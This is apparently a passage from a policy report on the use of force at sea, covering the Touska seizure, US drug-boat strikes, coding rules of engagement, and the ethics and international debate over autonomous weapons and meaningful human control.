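| What must be true | The state may lawfully stop the ship, and milder measures have failed | The ship is a military objective | An attack is under way or imminent |
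| What comes first | Signals, then usually warning shots, then a final warning | Checks on the target, and a warning if the ground is refusal to stop | A warning if time allows |
| Limit on harm | No more force than the stop requires, with every effort to protect life | Civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage | No more force than it takes to end the threat |

### The seizure of the Touska

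The USS Spruance followed the peacetime order of steps when it stopped the Touska on 19 April, even though the law of naval warfare applied. Lopez reports the most detailed timeline, which General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave.

The destroyer approached the Touska at about 4 a.m. US Eastern time and began issuing warnings. CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Disable Vessel Attempting to Enter Iranian Port, Violate Blockade* (2026) gives the Touska's speed as 17 knots. The crew did not comply, and at some point the destroyer fired five warning shots. CENTCOM then authorised disabling fire. A radio message, quoted in the headline of Hilotin's *'Touska, vacate your engine room'*, told the crew to leave the engine room, where the shells would land.

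At about 9 a.m. the destroyer fired nine inert rounds from its 5-inch gun into the Touska's engine room. Soon afterwards the Touska reported engine trouble and stopped. Marines slid down ropes from helicopters and took control of the ship. Caine and CENTCOM both describe six hours of warnings, but the times Caine gave are only five hours apart. Either way, the destroyer's crew had plenty of time to ask for permission and to check whether the Touska was changing its behaviour.

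Caine said the crew were safe in US custody. DW's *US transfers crew of seized Iranian ship to Pakistan* (2026) reports that 22 of them were to go home through Pakistan in early May. The United States also planned to return the ship after repairs, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Releases Additional Iranian Crewmembers to Pakistan for Repatriation* (2026).

Just Security considers the force lawful, given the warnings, the warning shots and the limited aim of the disabling fire. That conclusion seems right on the public facts, because the crew had refused for hours to stop.

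The least certain part is whether the engine room was empty. An inert shell carries no explosive, but one from a 5-inch gun weighs roughly 30 kilograms and could easily kill an engineer. Neither Caine nor CENTCOM explained how the destroyer's officers confirmed that the crew had left. The crew may have told them by radio, or the officers may have waited a reasonable time and assumed the crew had gone.

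In peacetime, the owner could also have asked why the Marines didn't board first. Caine described helicopter boardings of the Tifani and the Majestic X in the same week and mentioned no disabling fire in either. The navy could answer that a crew that has defied a destroyer for hours is more likely to resist a boarding party, and that landing on a ship moving at 17 knots is dangerous. A program comparing the options would need to estimate both risks, and it could not do so reliably from a handful of earlier boardings.

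### The strikes on suspected drug boats

Since September 2025, the US military has destroyed suspected drug boats in the Caribbean and eastern Pacific, usually killing the people on board. The strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people, according to Ceder's *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist* (2026). It was the 73rd strike the military had disclosed. Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) cites total death tolls of at least 246 from the Associated Press and at least 249 from UPI.

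US Southern Command, which runs the campaign, said "confirmed intelligence" showed that the boat was trafficking drugs along an established route. It did not name the dead, give their nationality or produce evidence of drugs.

CBS News' *Another U.S. strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat kills 4, SOUTHCOM says* reports that President Trump says the United States is in an armed conflict with Latin American cartels and that the strikes are a necessary escalation against drugs and overdose deaths. The administration also calls the strikes self-defence. Press reports in late 2025 described a classified Justice Department opinion that treats the boats as military targets because drug money pays for the cartels' weapons. On this view, the crews have no more right to a warning than the crew of an enemy minelayer.

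Critics reply that there is no armed conflict. A conflict between a state and a group requires an organised armed group and sustained, intense fighting, and smuggling cocaine is a crime rather than armed violence. If they are right, the peacetime standard applies, and killing suspects who pose no immediate threat to life is extrajudicial killing. Even in an armed conflict, the government would have to show that the people on each boat were fighters or were taking a direct part in hostilities. Freedom Bunker's *Boat Strikes Are Back* (2026), crediting Task & Purpose, reports that Ben Saul, a UN special rapporteur, concluded in September 2026 that the strikes were unlawful and plausibly amounted to crimes against humanity. The critics have the stronger case, because overdose deaths, however many, are not armed violence by a cartel.

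The strikes' effectiveness is also disputed. DNA India's *Six killed after US forces strike narco-trafficking vessel in Caribbean* (2026) points out that the fentanyl behind many overdose deaths usually comes overland from Mexico. Fewer boats at sea would do little to reduce that supply.

Under the peacetime standard, the government would also have to explain why it could not stop the boats by milder means. The US Coast Guard has had a helicopter unit for stopping such boats since the late 1990s. Its crews signal a speedboat, fire warning shots and then shoot out the engines with a rifle. A boat crew then boards, arrests the suspects and collects the drugs as evidence.

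Boarding also exposes mistakes. Senator Rand Paul said in October 2025 that about a quarter of the vessels the Coast Guard boards carry no drugs, according to Coast Guard figures. If the same share applied to 73 strikes, about 18 would have hit boats with no drugs aboard. The strikes may rest on better intelligence than ordinary boardings do, so the real number could be much lower. Outsiders cannot check this without searches or published evidence.

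Two lawsuits may reveal some of the facts. The families of two Trinidadian men killed in October 2025 have sued in Massachusetts. In November 2026 Ecuadorian fishermen sued in Pittsburgh, alleging that two armed drones from a US vessel hit their boat in March. Freedom Bunker reports that two of the 17 crew suffered severe burns, and that Ecuador's navy had inspected the boat hours earlier and found no contraband. No court has ruled on these claims. If the inspection took place as described, a call to the Ecuadorian navy could have dispelled the suspicion that the boat carried contraband.

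#### The second strike on survivors

In early September 2025, US forces disabled a boat and then killed the survivors with a follow-up strike. Some Democratic lawmakers and legal experts called this a crime, while the administration and some Republicans said it was lawful, according to The Independent's *US strikes three more alleged drug boats, leaving three dead*. Senator Tom Cotton, who watched the video, said the two survivors were trying to right a boat loaded with drugs and stay in the fight.

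The government's theory that this is an armed conflict makes the strike harder to defend. In an armed conflict between states, the Second Geneva Convention protects shipwrecked members of the armed forces, and customary law protects the shipwrecked in other armed conflicts too. The Pentagon's law of war manual uses an order to fire on the shipwrecked as an example of a clearly illegal order. Shipwrecked people lose this protection if they commit a hostile act, so Cotton's account would matter only if righting a drug boat counted as a hostile act. The argument for the strike is even weaker in peacetime, because there is time for a coast guard cutter to reach two people clinging to a wreck.

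US forces handled a later case differently. On 30 December 2025 they struck three boats travelling together. Three people died on the first boat, and those on the other two jumped overboard and swam clear before aircraft destroyed their boats. The Maritime Executive's *Search Launched for Four Survivors After U.S. Strike on Three Drug Boats* reports that Southern Command then notified the Coast Guard, which had four survivors to look for. It was therefore possible to call for rescue in this case. Southern Command did not say at the time whether anyone had been found.

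#### What is known about software's part

Southern Command's public statements on these strikes refer to intelligence and smuggling routes but do not explain how analysts chose a boat. Software could have ranked the tracks, matched a boat to earlier images or played no part. The Ecuadorian lawsuit's reference to drones does not show whether software helped choose the boats, since a person can steer a drone and choose its target.

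Software is good at measuring whether a boat is "along established narco-trafficking routes", but the phrase also fits every fishing boat on the same route. A court hearing one of the lawsuits could usefully ask for any score the boat received, the evidence behind that score and the name of the person who accepted it.

### Turning a rule on force into code

Rules of engagement often contain sentences like "Fire at the engine only if the ship ignores warnings and no lesser means will stop it." The table separates the facts in this rule that code can verify from the questions that a person must judge.

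| Part of the rule | What code can verify | What a person must judge |
|---|---|---|
| "Warnings" | Time, channel and wording of each message; number and direction of warning shots | Did anyone on board hear and understand them? |
| "Ignores" | Time elapsed; changes in speed and course | Is the ship refusing, or is it slow or unable to respond? |
| "No lesser means" | Which boats and helicopters are within reach; distance to port or neutral waters | Would any of them work, and is it still necessary to stop the ship now? |
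| "Fire at the engine" | Range, angle and sea state; whether the aim point matches the ship's plans | Who is near the engine, and could the shots start a fire or sink the ship? |

Suppose a navy programs the rule with fixed thresholds. The software recommends disabling fire if the ship has received three radio warnings and two warning shots, an hour has passed since the first warning, the range is under two nautical miles, and the ship is still moving faster than five knots ten minutes after the last shot. At 3.10 a.m. a loaded tanker meets every condition, although it has slowed from 14 knots to 9.

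The warning shots woke the master, who ordered the engine stopped. The tanker is obeying but has not yet slowed below the program's threshold. An engineer has gone down to the engine room to deal with an alarm that the sudden stop set off. The program's recommendation follows its rule exactly as coded but breaks the rule the navy intended.

The programmers could fix part of this by checking whether the ship is slowing. But a smuggler could then gain an hour by slowing a knot every few minutes. The programmers could add a minimum rate of slowing for each type of ship, but some honest ships would fail to meet it because of a damaged engine or a strong current. Each threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another, and a commander should know which mistakes the navy has chosen to accept.

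A database field for "people near engine" may stay empty because nobody can see through the hull. If the program treats an empty field as "nobody there", it permits firing without knowing whether anyone is near the engine. Programmers can avoid this by giving the field three values (yes, no and unknown) and making "unknown" block the recommendation until a person resolves it. The officer could ask the master to gather the crew on deck, or wait for a helicopter to count them.

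The "no lesser means" rule has the same problem, because a program can compare only the options on its list. If nobody has entered the allied patrol boat 40 miles ahead, the program may report that disabling fire is the only way to stop the ship. The list should also include waiting. A tanker traveling at 10 knots takes 20 hours to cover 200 nautical miles, so firing now may be convenient but not necessary.

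The coded checks should therefore be able to block fire but never authorise it. If no warning has been logged, the program should stop the process. If every check passes, an officer must still answer the questions in the right-hand column and record the answers. Permission should cover a stated number of rounds and lapse if the ship slows, turns or replies. With nine rounds, for example, someone should check the target's speed between shots if the rate of fire allows.

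People fail at these judgements too, and the four cases support that. Guinea's officers fired without signalling, and the Danish captain was probably angry. A program that locked the gun until it had recorded a signal would have helped in the Saiga case. It would also have stopped the Danish captain from firing solid shot at the Red Crusader without warning, though it would not have made him keep trying other means. These are good reasons to have the lock, which doesn't require the program to decide when to fire.

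A lock would have given the I'm Alone less protection, because the cutter's crew intended to sink it. The program could forbid aiming below the waterline, but a navy may have lawful reasons to sink a ship in wartime, so someone would have to be able to remove the restriction. The rules for peacetime, wartime and self-defence should therefore be kept in separate sets, and switching between them should require a named officer's order. A ship's failure to answer the radio should never cause the program to switch sets by itself.

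The C.E. Thornton incident would have been the hardest case for the program. The gunboats could have passed every check because they used the radio, gave a deadline, repeated the message and did not fire. The message itself was unlawful, so a navy should have a lawyer approve the wording of any warning its software can send, and in disputed waters, an officer should decide whether to send it.

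## Which decisions should stay with people on ethical grounds

Some people would object to letting a program decide to fire even if it applied the rules on force as reliably as a good officer does. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) borrows the International Committee of the Red Cross's distinction between ethical objections that depend on the limits of the technology and those that would apply even to a perfect program. The first kind weakens as software improves, but better test results cannot answer the second.

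### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, then the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, made an objection of the second kind in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. He argued that even if autonomous weapons could obey the law and save lives on average, letting them choose whom to kill would still be wrong, because a human being somewhere has to make the decision to kill and take responsibility for each life lost. Machines cannot do this, in his view, because they "lack morality and mortality". When he presented the report, he said that taking any human life deserves at least some deliberation, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*.

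In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, the philosopher Peter Asaro (2012) had already turned this idea into a duty, arguing that nobody may take a life without "an informed and considered human decision" in each use of force. He reads the laws of war as requiring soldiers not only to calculate but also to interpret the situation and appreciate the seriousness of what they are about to do. He compares this to a fair trial, where the accused can argue that a rule does not fit the case. Kahn (2022) calls the resulting view "Prohibitionism" and sees much in its favour, but explores an alternative.

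The dignity argument works better as a claim about what a state owes people before it fires than as a claim about how they die. On this version, someone should consider their lives and be able to decide against firing. If a tanker refuses for five hours to stop and a shell aimed at its engine kills an engineer, he is dead whether an officer or a program ordered the shot. Naval gunners have also shelled ships for centuries without knowing who was aboard, and it is hard to find dignity in those deaths. But a blockade force that has spent five hours issuing warnings has time for a person to consider the crew's lives, though a missile defence system may not.

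### Whether a machine can act for moral reasons

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make two arguments. The first is that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so no program can reproduce it. The second is that even a program that always chose as a good person would could not do so for the right reasons. They compare such a program to a sociopathic soldier who obeys the laws of war but does not care about anyone he kills. Many people would be uneasy about sending him to fight even if he never made a mistake. The second argument shows only that the machine's decision is deficient in one respect, and other considerations could outweigh that deficiency.

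One reply is that a shell has no reasons either, and people judge the officer who fires it. They could likewise judge a commander's reasons for activating an autonomous weapon. But those reasons usually concern blockade runners in general, and may not apply to a particular ship that ignores an order because its master is rushing a dying sailor to port.

People may hold fire even when the law allows them to shoot. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from the former US soldier Paul Scharre, in which a young Afghan girl herding goats circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, but a machine programmed to kill lawful targets might have. At sea, the equivalent might be a boy on a fishing boat who radios a destroyer's position to the enemy. Passing on intelligence can cost a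 boat its legal protection, but many officers would chase the boat away instead of sinking it.

Programmers could add an exception for children, but then they would need another for a father whom the enemy had forced to make the call. Officers are not reliably merciful either, and an angry one might fire on the boy. The argument is therefore a good reason to let a person spare a target that the software has approved, but not to let a person fire when the software has found that firing would be illegal.

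### The accuracy argument

The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks software could follow the laws of war better than people do. He has proposed an "ethical governor", a component that blocks any action the law forbids. Heyns acknowledges that a robot would not usually act out of revenge, panic or fear. The argument applies to some failures at sea. The Danish captain who fired on the Red Crusader was probably resentful, and watch officers are often exhausted.

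The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support Systems* says that these systems are often more precise than people. Greater precision is weaker evidence for delegating the decision to fire, because a gun can hit the engine it is aimed at even when nobody should have fired it.

If software makes fewer mistakes, refusing to use it can lead to more deaths. Suppose crews wrongly fire on four of every 1,000 ships they stop, and software acting alone would wrongly fire on one. A navy that keeps the software out accepts three extra wrongful shootings per 1,000 stops. Heyns reports an argument that states might even have a duty to use the better system, much as some human rights groups have said that armies with "smart" bombs should use them instead of less accurate ones. Asaro replies that how well a machine performs and whether it ought to decide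 are separate questions. That is true, but the distinction doesn't reduce the harm to the crews of the three extra ships.

A navy can avoid most of this dilemma by allowing the gun to fire only if the software would have fired and an officer also gives the order. With the rates above, this rule produces at most one wrongful shooting per 1,000 stops even if the officer approves everything the software proposes, and an attentive officer might prevent that one too.

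However, either of them can block a justified shot. In most interdictions, the ship then gets farther before someone stops it. When an explosive boat is heading for a crewed ship, blocking or delaying a shot could get people killed, so the accuracy argument for letting software act alone is much stronger in that case.

### Safer crews and easier force

Boarding a ship is dangerous. In January 2024 two US Navy SEALs drowned while trying to board a dhow off Somalia at night. An uncrewed boat could make the first approach, look for weapons and follow the ship until conditions improved, although people would still have to search the ship. But a remotely controlled boat protects sailors just as well as one that makes its own decisions, so crew safety is a reason to use uncrewed vessels but is little reason to let software decide when to fire.

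Removing crews may also make it easier to decide to use force. Heyns argues that people hesitate to use force partly because they fear being killed, losing people they love or having to kill. Distance weakens all three fears, and a public that expects no casualties may stop paying attention. He adds that comparing a robot with a soldier can be misleading, because a government without public support for sending soldiers might have used no force if it had no robots. Asaro makes a similar point about the political risks of going to war.

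This reasoning might seem to condemn every weapon that protects its user. Heyns replies that reducing one side's risk is different from removing it entirely. His distinction does not help much with interdictions, because a destroyer facing an unarmed cargo ship already runs very little risk. The argument is stronger when it considers total injuries. Suppose a navy with crewed boats makes 40 stops a year and injures someone in one of every 20, or two stops a year. Uncrewed boats halve the injury rate but make stops so easy that the navy carries out 200 a year, and the number in which someone is injured rises to five.

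Heyns warned in 2013 that states might use autonomous weapons to fight "wars" against drugs. The American strikes on suspected drug boats, which expose the attackers to very little danger, are consistent with his warning, but nobody has shown that low risk caused the campaign or that software chose the targets. Uncrewed boats could also reduce the use of force, because a government that can use one to follow a suspect vessel for two days has an alternative to bombing it.

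Routine can also weaken restraint. *Crimes of Dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise both their users and their targets. An officer who clears sixty recommendations in a watch could be affected in a similar way, even without autonomous weapons, because each ship becomes another entry to close.

### When the interdicting vessel has no crew

A sailor who fires at an approaching speedboat usually does so because it might kill the people on his ship. If the fishing boat that the Rappahannock's security team fired on in 2012 had been approaching an uncrewed vessel far from anyone else, there would have been no crew to defend. The operator could have let the fishing boat come alongside and seen that it carried fishermen, with only the uncrewed vessel at risk.

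According to Asaro, part of Arkin's case for autonomous weapons is that a machine can be sacrificed where nobody would expect a soldier to give up their life. Heyns also accepts that robots "can shoot second", moving closer to an unknown person and firing only if fired upon. An uncrewed vessel that is alone should show even more restraint, because an attack on it threatens only property, and protecting property is a poor reason to kill. It can turn away, sound a siren, film the attackers, erase its data or let them take the vessel. A navy may get the vessel back, as the Americans did from Iran in 2022.

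The same reasoning applies if the vessel loses contact with its operator. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally confirms a target through its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence. If its communications fail and it has only the camera, it may no longer have enough evidence and may have to withdraw. Withdrawing is almost always acceptable for a vessel with no one aboard.

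Even when a vessel has no crew, other people may be in danger. Suppose an uncrewed vessel is five nautical miles ahead of a tanker with a crew of 20, and a speedboat passes it at 30 knots, heading for the tanker, which it will reach in ten minutes. The operator has a reason to use force to defend the tanker's crew, but also has time to warn the tanker, put the uncrewed vessel in the way and watch how the speedboat reacts. If the speedboat instead appears while a boarding team is climbing a ladder beside the uncrewed vessel, the operator may have only seconds to decide.

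The software needs data on where people are. Before firing, the operator should be able to say who is in danger, not just that the vessel is under attack. Losing the vessel can endanger people indirectly, for instance if it carries missiles that the attackers could use or is the only craft tracking a minelayer. The operator should then justify force by the danger to those people.

A navy might also worry that thieves will target vessels that never shoot back. It could keep dangerous weapons off vessels that patrol alone, or send an escort, and either measure would be much easier to justify than killing a thief to discourage others.

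A belligerent has a legal right to attack an enemy warship even when it is not acting in self-defence. But when its own vessel has no crew to protect, the decision is usually less urgent, so a person has more time to make it.

### Orders, diversions and disabling fire

The arguments about killing do not directly apply to an order to stop, but Asaro suggests that similar ones might apply to automated arrests, searches and restrictions on movement, because these also override people's rights.

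This goes too far if it means that a person must approve every radio call. A mistaken order to stop is usually easy to correct if the ship's master can reach someone with the power to withdraw it. The master can then explain that a sailor aboard is injured or that the navy has confused the ship with another. That gives the crew much of what Asaro values in a fair hearing, which they don't get if the software sends orders but cannot connect the master to a person.

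Diversion needs more care. Sending a well-supplied tanker to another port may delay it by a few days, but sending a ship through mined water, or into a storm when it is short of fuel, could kill its crew. A program that has only the ship's position and course cannot distinguish these cases, so an officer should ask about fuel, damage and the crew's health before ordering a long diversion.

Disabling fire plainly endangers life. Stop Killer Robots' *Targeting people and digital dehumanisation* calls for a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target people. A gun aimed at an engine might fall outside that ban, although engineers work beside engines. Asaro's definition of an autonomous weapon system fits ships better because it covers any "potentially lethal force". When the USS Spruance fired on the Touska, an engineer who had stayed behind could have been killed even though there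 was no intention to kill.

The objections are much weaker when the target has no people on it, as with a drug-carrying underwater drone. The remaining worry is that the software may have mistaken a crewed craft for an uncrewed one, so a person should check for that before firing.

### Recommending release and recommending fire

Suppose a program estimates an 80 per cent chance that a detained ship is innocent and recommends releasing it. On another day it estimates an 80 per cent chance that a ship is running the blockade and recommends firing at its engine. The officer should not treat these recommendations alike, because a mistaken shot may kill someone innocent, while another patrol may later stop a smuggler's ship that was released by mistake.

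The case against delegation is also much weaker for decisions to release a ship, since release does not itself kill anyone and restores the crew's freedom of movement. A navy could reasonably let software remove a ship from a watch list without human approval. It should be more careful with a ship that may be carrying captives, or weapons for an imminent attack, because releasing it could lead to deaths. If the navy's own gunfire has disabled a ship, the ship also needs help before it can leave.

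An officer must be able to release a ship when the software has made no recommendation. Otherwise a crew could spend days in detention because a registry was slow to update its records.

### What people in nine countries think

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. The polling firm Ipsos collected the answers between 28 January and 2 March 2026, before the blockade began and almost entirely before the war with Iran. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). The table gives average ratings for three of these uses. Its last column shows agreement, also from 1 to 7, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control.

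| Country | Find supply routes in satellite images | Identify targets for air strikes | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Never without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
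| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in every country, but its average fell below the midpoint only in Britain. That seems inconsistent with the last column. One likely explanation is that the question described a defence system that destroys "enemy units", which may not have made respondents think of people. The averages also leave out respondents who chose "cannot assess", who made up 28.5 per cent in France and 6.6 per cent in China.

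Belief that AI benefits society was the best predictor of support across the six uses. Each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 for each extra point of hawkishness. Principled opposition to lethal autonomy had almost no association with overall support, but it predicted lower support for the fully autonomous weapon.

These results do not settle the moral question, because a majority can approve of something wrong, and someone's general opinion of AI is no reason for or against firing on a particular tanker. The survey also had no questions about ships or criminal suspects, and it did not include Iran, India or Ecuador, whose sailors and fishermen have been subject to such decisions.

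Public opinion still has some relevance because the Martens Clause, a long-standing provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of public conscience". Heyns cites the clause in discussing which weapons states should restrict. The survey is some evidence of what the public conscience might be, but people who had heard the arguments might answer differently.

### Where the arguments agree and divide

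The arguments all support having a person decide, whenever there is time, whether to fire at people or at a ship whose crew the shot could kill. Supporters of more accurate software give up little by accepting this if the software can still block a shot, and they should also accept that a person may always choose to spare a target. A navy should not kill anyone merely to save an uncrewed vessel, because no one's life depends on the vessel.

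The arguments conflict when an attack on a crewed ship leaves no time for a person to order a response. Heyns asks for deliberation where it is feasible, which seems to allow an automatic defence, but Asaro requires a human decision in every use of force, which rules it out. An automatic defence is easier to justify against a missile than against a speedboat, which may have a fisherman at the wheel.

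The accuracy argument and Asaro's position also conflict over disabling fire when the engine room appears to be empty. If the software can judge whether the room is empty better than a tired officer can, the accuracy argument supports letting it decide. Asaro would still require a person to decide, because the shot could kill someone. Requiring a person is the better rule for a blockade, where waiting usually does little harm.

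The threshold argument raises the question of whether a state should make interdiction so easy, which cannot be settled by rules for individual shots. A government that buys uncrewed vessels should publish how many ships it stops and how many people it hurts each year, so that the public can see whether safer stops have led to more injuries overall.

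## What meaningful human control requires

If a rule requires a person to decide whether to fire, it must be clear what counts as deciding. An officer who reads the radio log, watches the ship and then gives the order has clearly decided. But an officer who accepts the software's fiftieth recommendation of the shift without reading it is also recorded as having decided. "Meaningful human control" is the usual term for what the first officer has and the second lacks. Campaigners, philosophers and governments disagree about what that is, and some governments don't want the phrase in law at all.

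### From a slogan to a set of tests

The British campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in April 2013, in a paper on British policy that called for such control over each individual attack. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes set out what this requires. They started from the claim that a machine should not use force without any human control, and added that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer suggests it, without understanding the situation, is not in control either. In their view, the technology must be predictable, reliable and transparent, and its user needs accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings. Someone must also be able to intervene in time, and someone must be accountable for the result.

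Most later texts concern weapons that fire without approval. Roff and Moyes's example of the person pressing "fire" extends the idea to recommendation systems.

In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), the American analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre focus mainly on the operator, who must make an informed, conscious decision to use the weapon and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure the action is lawful. Good design, testing and training must also give the operator effective control. Horowitz and Scharre use existing weapons as their benchmark because a definition that no past weapon could meet would be of little use. This benchmark could excuse forces that have always fired with little information, although the requirement that operators know enough to judge lawfulness limits this.

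The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven pay less attention to the operator's state of mind. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they set two conditions, tracking and tracing, for the whole system of people, procedures and software. Tracking means that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. One can test this by imagining a changed fact, such as a rescue helicopter hovering over the tanker's stern, and asking whether the gun would still fire. Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

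Both conditions can hold when nobody is watching at the moment of firing, an arrangement that Asaro, for one, would reject. Tracking is also hard to verify, because a navy can test for a known reason such as the helicopter but not for every reason that might matter.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) focuses on limits that an inspector could check. In 2021 it recommended banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use, along with human supervision and the ability to switch the weapon off. In a working paper for the last expert session in Geneva, the ICRC (2026) again recommended a ban on targeting people directly and proposed restricting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature".

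The ICRC's rule would restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military objectives by nature. For interdiction, this restriction matters more than any limit on time or area. A warship is a military objective by nature, but a merchant ship becomes one only through its use or conduct. An autonomous weapon could therefore never fire on a merchant ship running a blockade, however many warnings the ship had ignored.

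### The American standard

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not mention meaningful human control. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government explained that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the situation, and that judgment does not require manual control of the weapon. That flexibility is sensible for a force with thousands of kinds of weapon, but it also makes the standard hard to fail, because the directive sets no minimum time, information or attention for the person making the judgment.

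The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else to stop or ask the operator for further input. It requires senior Pentagon officials to approve an autonomous weapon system before it is developed and again before it is fielded.

The 2023 version exempts some systems from that senior review. One exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or a staffed base against "time-critical or saturation attacks", which are too fast or too numerous for people to answer one at a time. Another covers operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels. Both apply only to "materiel targets", meaning objects rather than people. Exempt weapons must still meet the requirement for human judgement.

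An incoming missile clearly fits this wording, but a crewed speedboat is harder to classify because it is an object with people aboard. If it counts as materiel, the navy could field a gun that automatically fires at boats approaching an uncrewed vessel, without a senior official having to review the weapon first. That gun needs the review more than a destroyer's missile defence does, because it would protect only an uncrewed vessel.

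The 2023 text was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a revision. The deadline was 90 days, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for China's Xinhua news agency. The Pentagon had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues that the definitions need only an update.

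### What governments argued about

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. In 2023 the members told a group of government experts to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument it would be, according to the mandate reproduced by the United Nations (2025).

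*Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records a May 2025 debate about the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the experts' drafts used. The United States objected that no treaty or customary rule requires human control and that states understand the phrase differently. It said the group should spell out existing law and the measures that help forces comply with it. Russia called the phrase subjective and said it had no general relation to international law. Israel also opposed the phrase.

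The American description of existing law is probably right. Britain and Australia, which supported the phrase, both accepted that human control is not a separate legal requirement, although Britain considered it essential for obeying existing rules. But the absence of a rule is not an argument against making one, as Austria pointed out, citing the treaty on cluster munitions. The complaint about differing interpretations is more serious, since the accounts above conflict. Article 36 replied that the phrase is shorthand and that specific obligations must give it substance.

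Several delegations separated judgement from control. For Britain, judgement means deciding where, when and how to use a weapon, while control means being able to intervene and limit its effects. On a destroyer, the captain exercises judgement in choosing to fire at an engine, and a lock that stops the gun after nine rounds provides control. A ship can have control without judgement if the lock is reliable but the captain never thinks about the target.

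There was more agreement about when people must exercise control. Australia, Brazil, France, Germany and Russia thought that people need not always control a weapon directly while it selects and engages a target. The ICRC likewise said that people must control the weapon's effects, which does not require constant steering. Human Rights Watch, however, wanted people to exercise control at the time of the attack, because the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can change after someone sets the weapon's limits. It added that the control a kill switch provides depends on how much time the operator has to use it.

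Ireland suggested that weapons might need less direct control in places with few civilians, such as the open sea. This makes sense for a battle between warships, but in an interdiction the civilians are aboard the target, so the empty water around it does little to protect them.

### The December draft and the September report

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (18 December 2025), the expert group's provisional draft, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A system still counts if a person sets the target's parameters beforehand, or if its user intends only to damage an object. A gun that disabled engines on its own would therefore qualify even if it never killed anyone.

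The draft prohibits using such weapons if they cannot comply with international humanitarian law, or if their users cannot anticipate and limit the effects as that law requires. It also lists practical measures, which states "should" take:

- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that the weapon can carry out by itself;
- prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters, including through learning during the mission;
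- make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can deactivate, neutralise or destroy itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Suppose a navy authorises an armed drone boat to carry out up to two engagements over six hours in an area of sea 20 nautical miles square. With these limits, the boat can make at most two mistakes, but either engagement could still be wrong because a fishing boat can wander into the area. How well such advance authorisation works depends on how accurately the person setting the limits can predict who will enter.

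The group's last session ended in the early hours of 5 September 2026, but its report is dated 4 September because the chair had stopped the clock. According to IANS, which relayed reporting by The Washington Post, American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the final day. UN staff had switched off the cameras, and civil society observers had to leave. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

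| Subject | December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Those that can identify, select and engage without an operator's intervention | Kept, with the emphasis on capability |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Law that users must obey | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only |
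| Ethical considerations | States should have due regard for them | Cut |
| Design and development | Covered along with use | Cut |
| Limits on targets, duration, area and number of engagements | Included | Not among the reported cuts |
| Deactivation | Included | Not among the reported cuts |

On 4 September, Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control" and to keep the provision on deactivation. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

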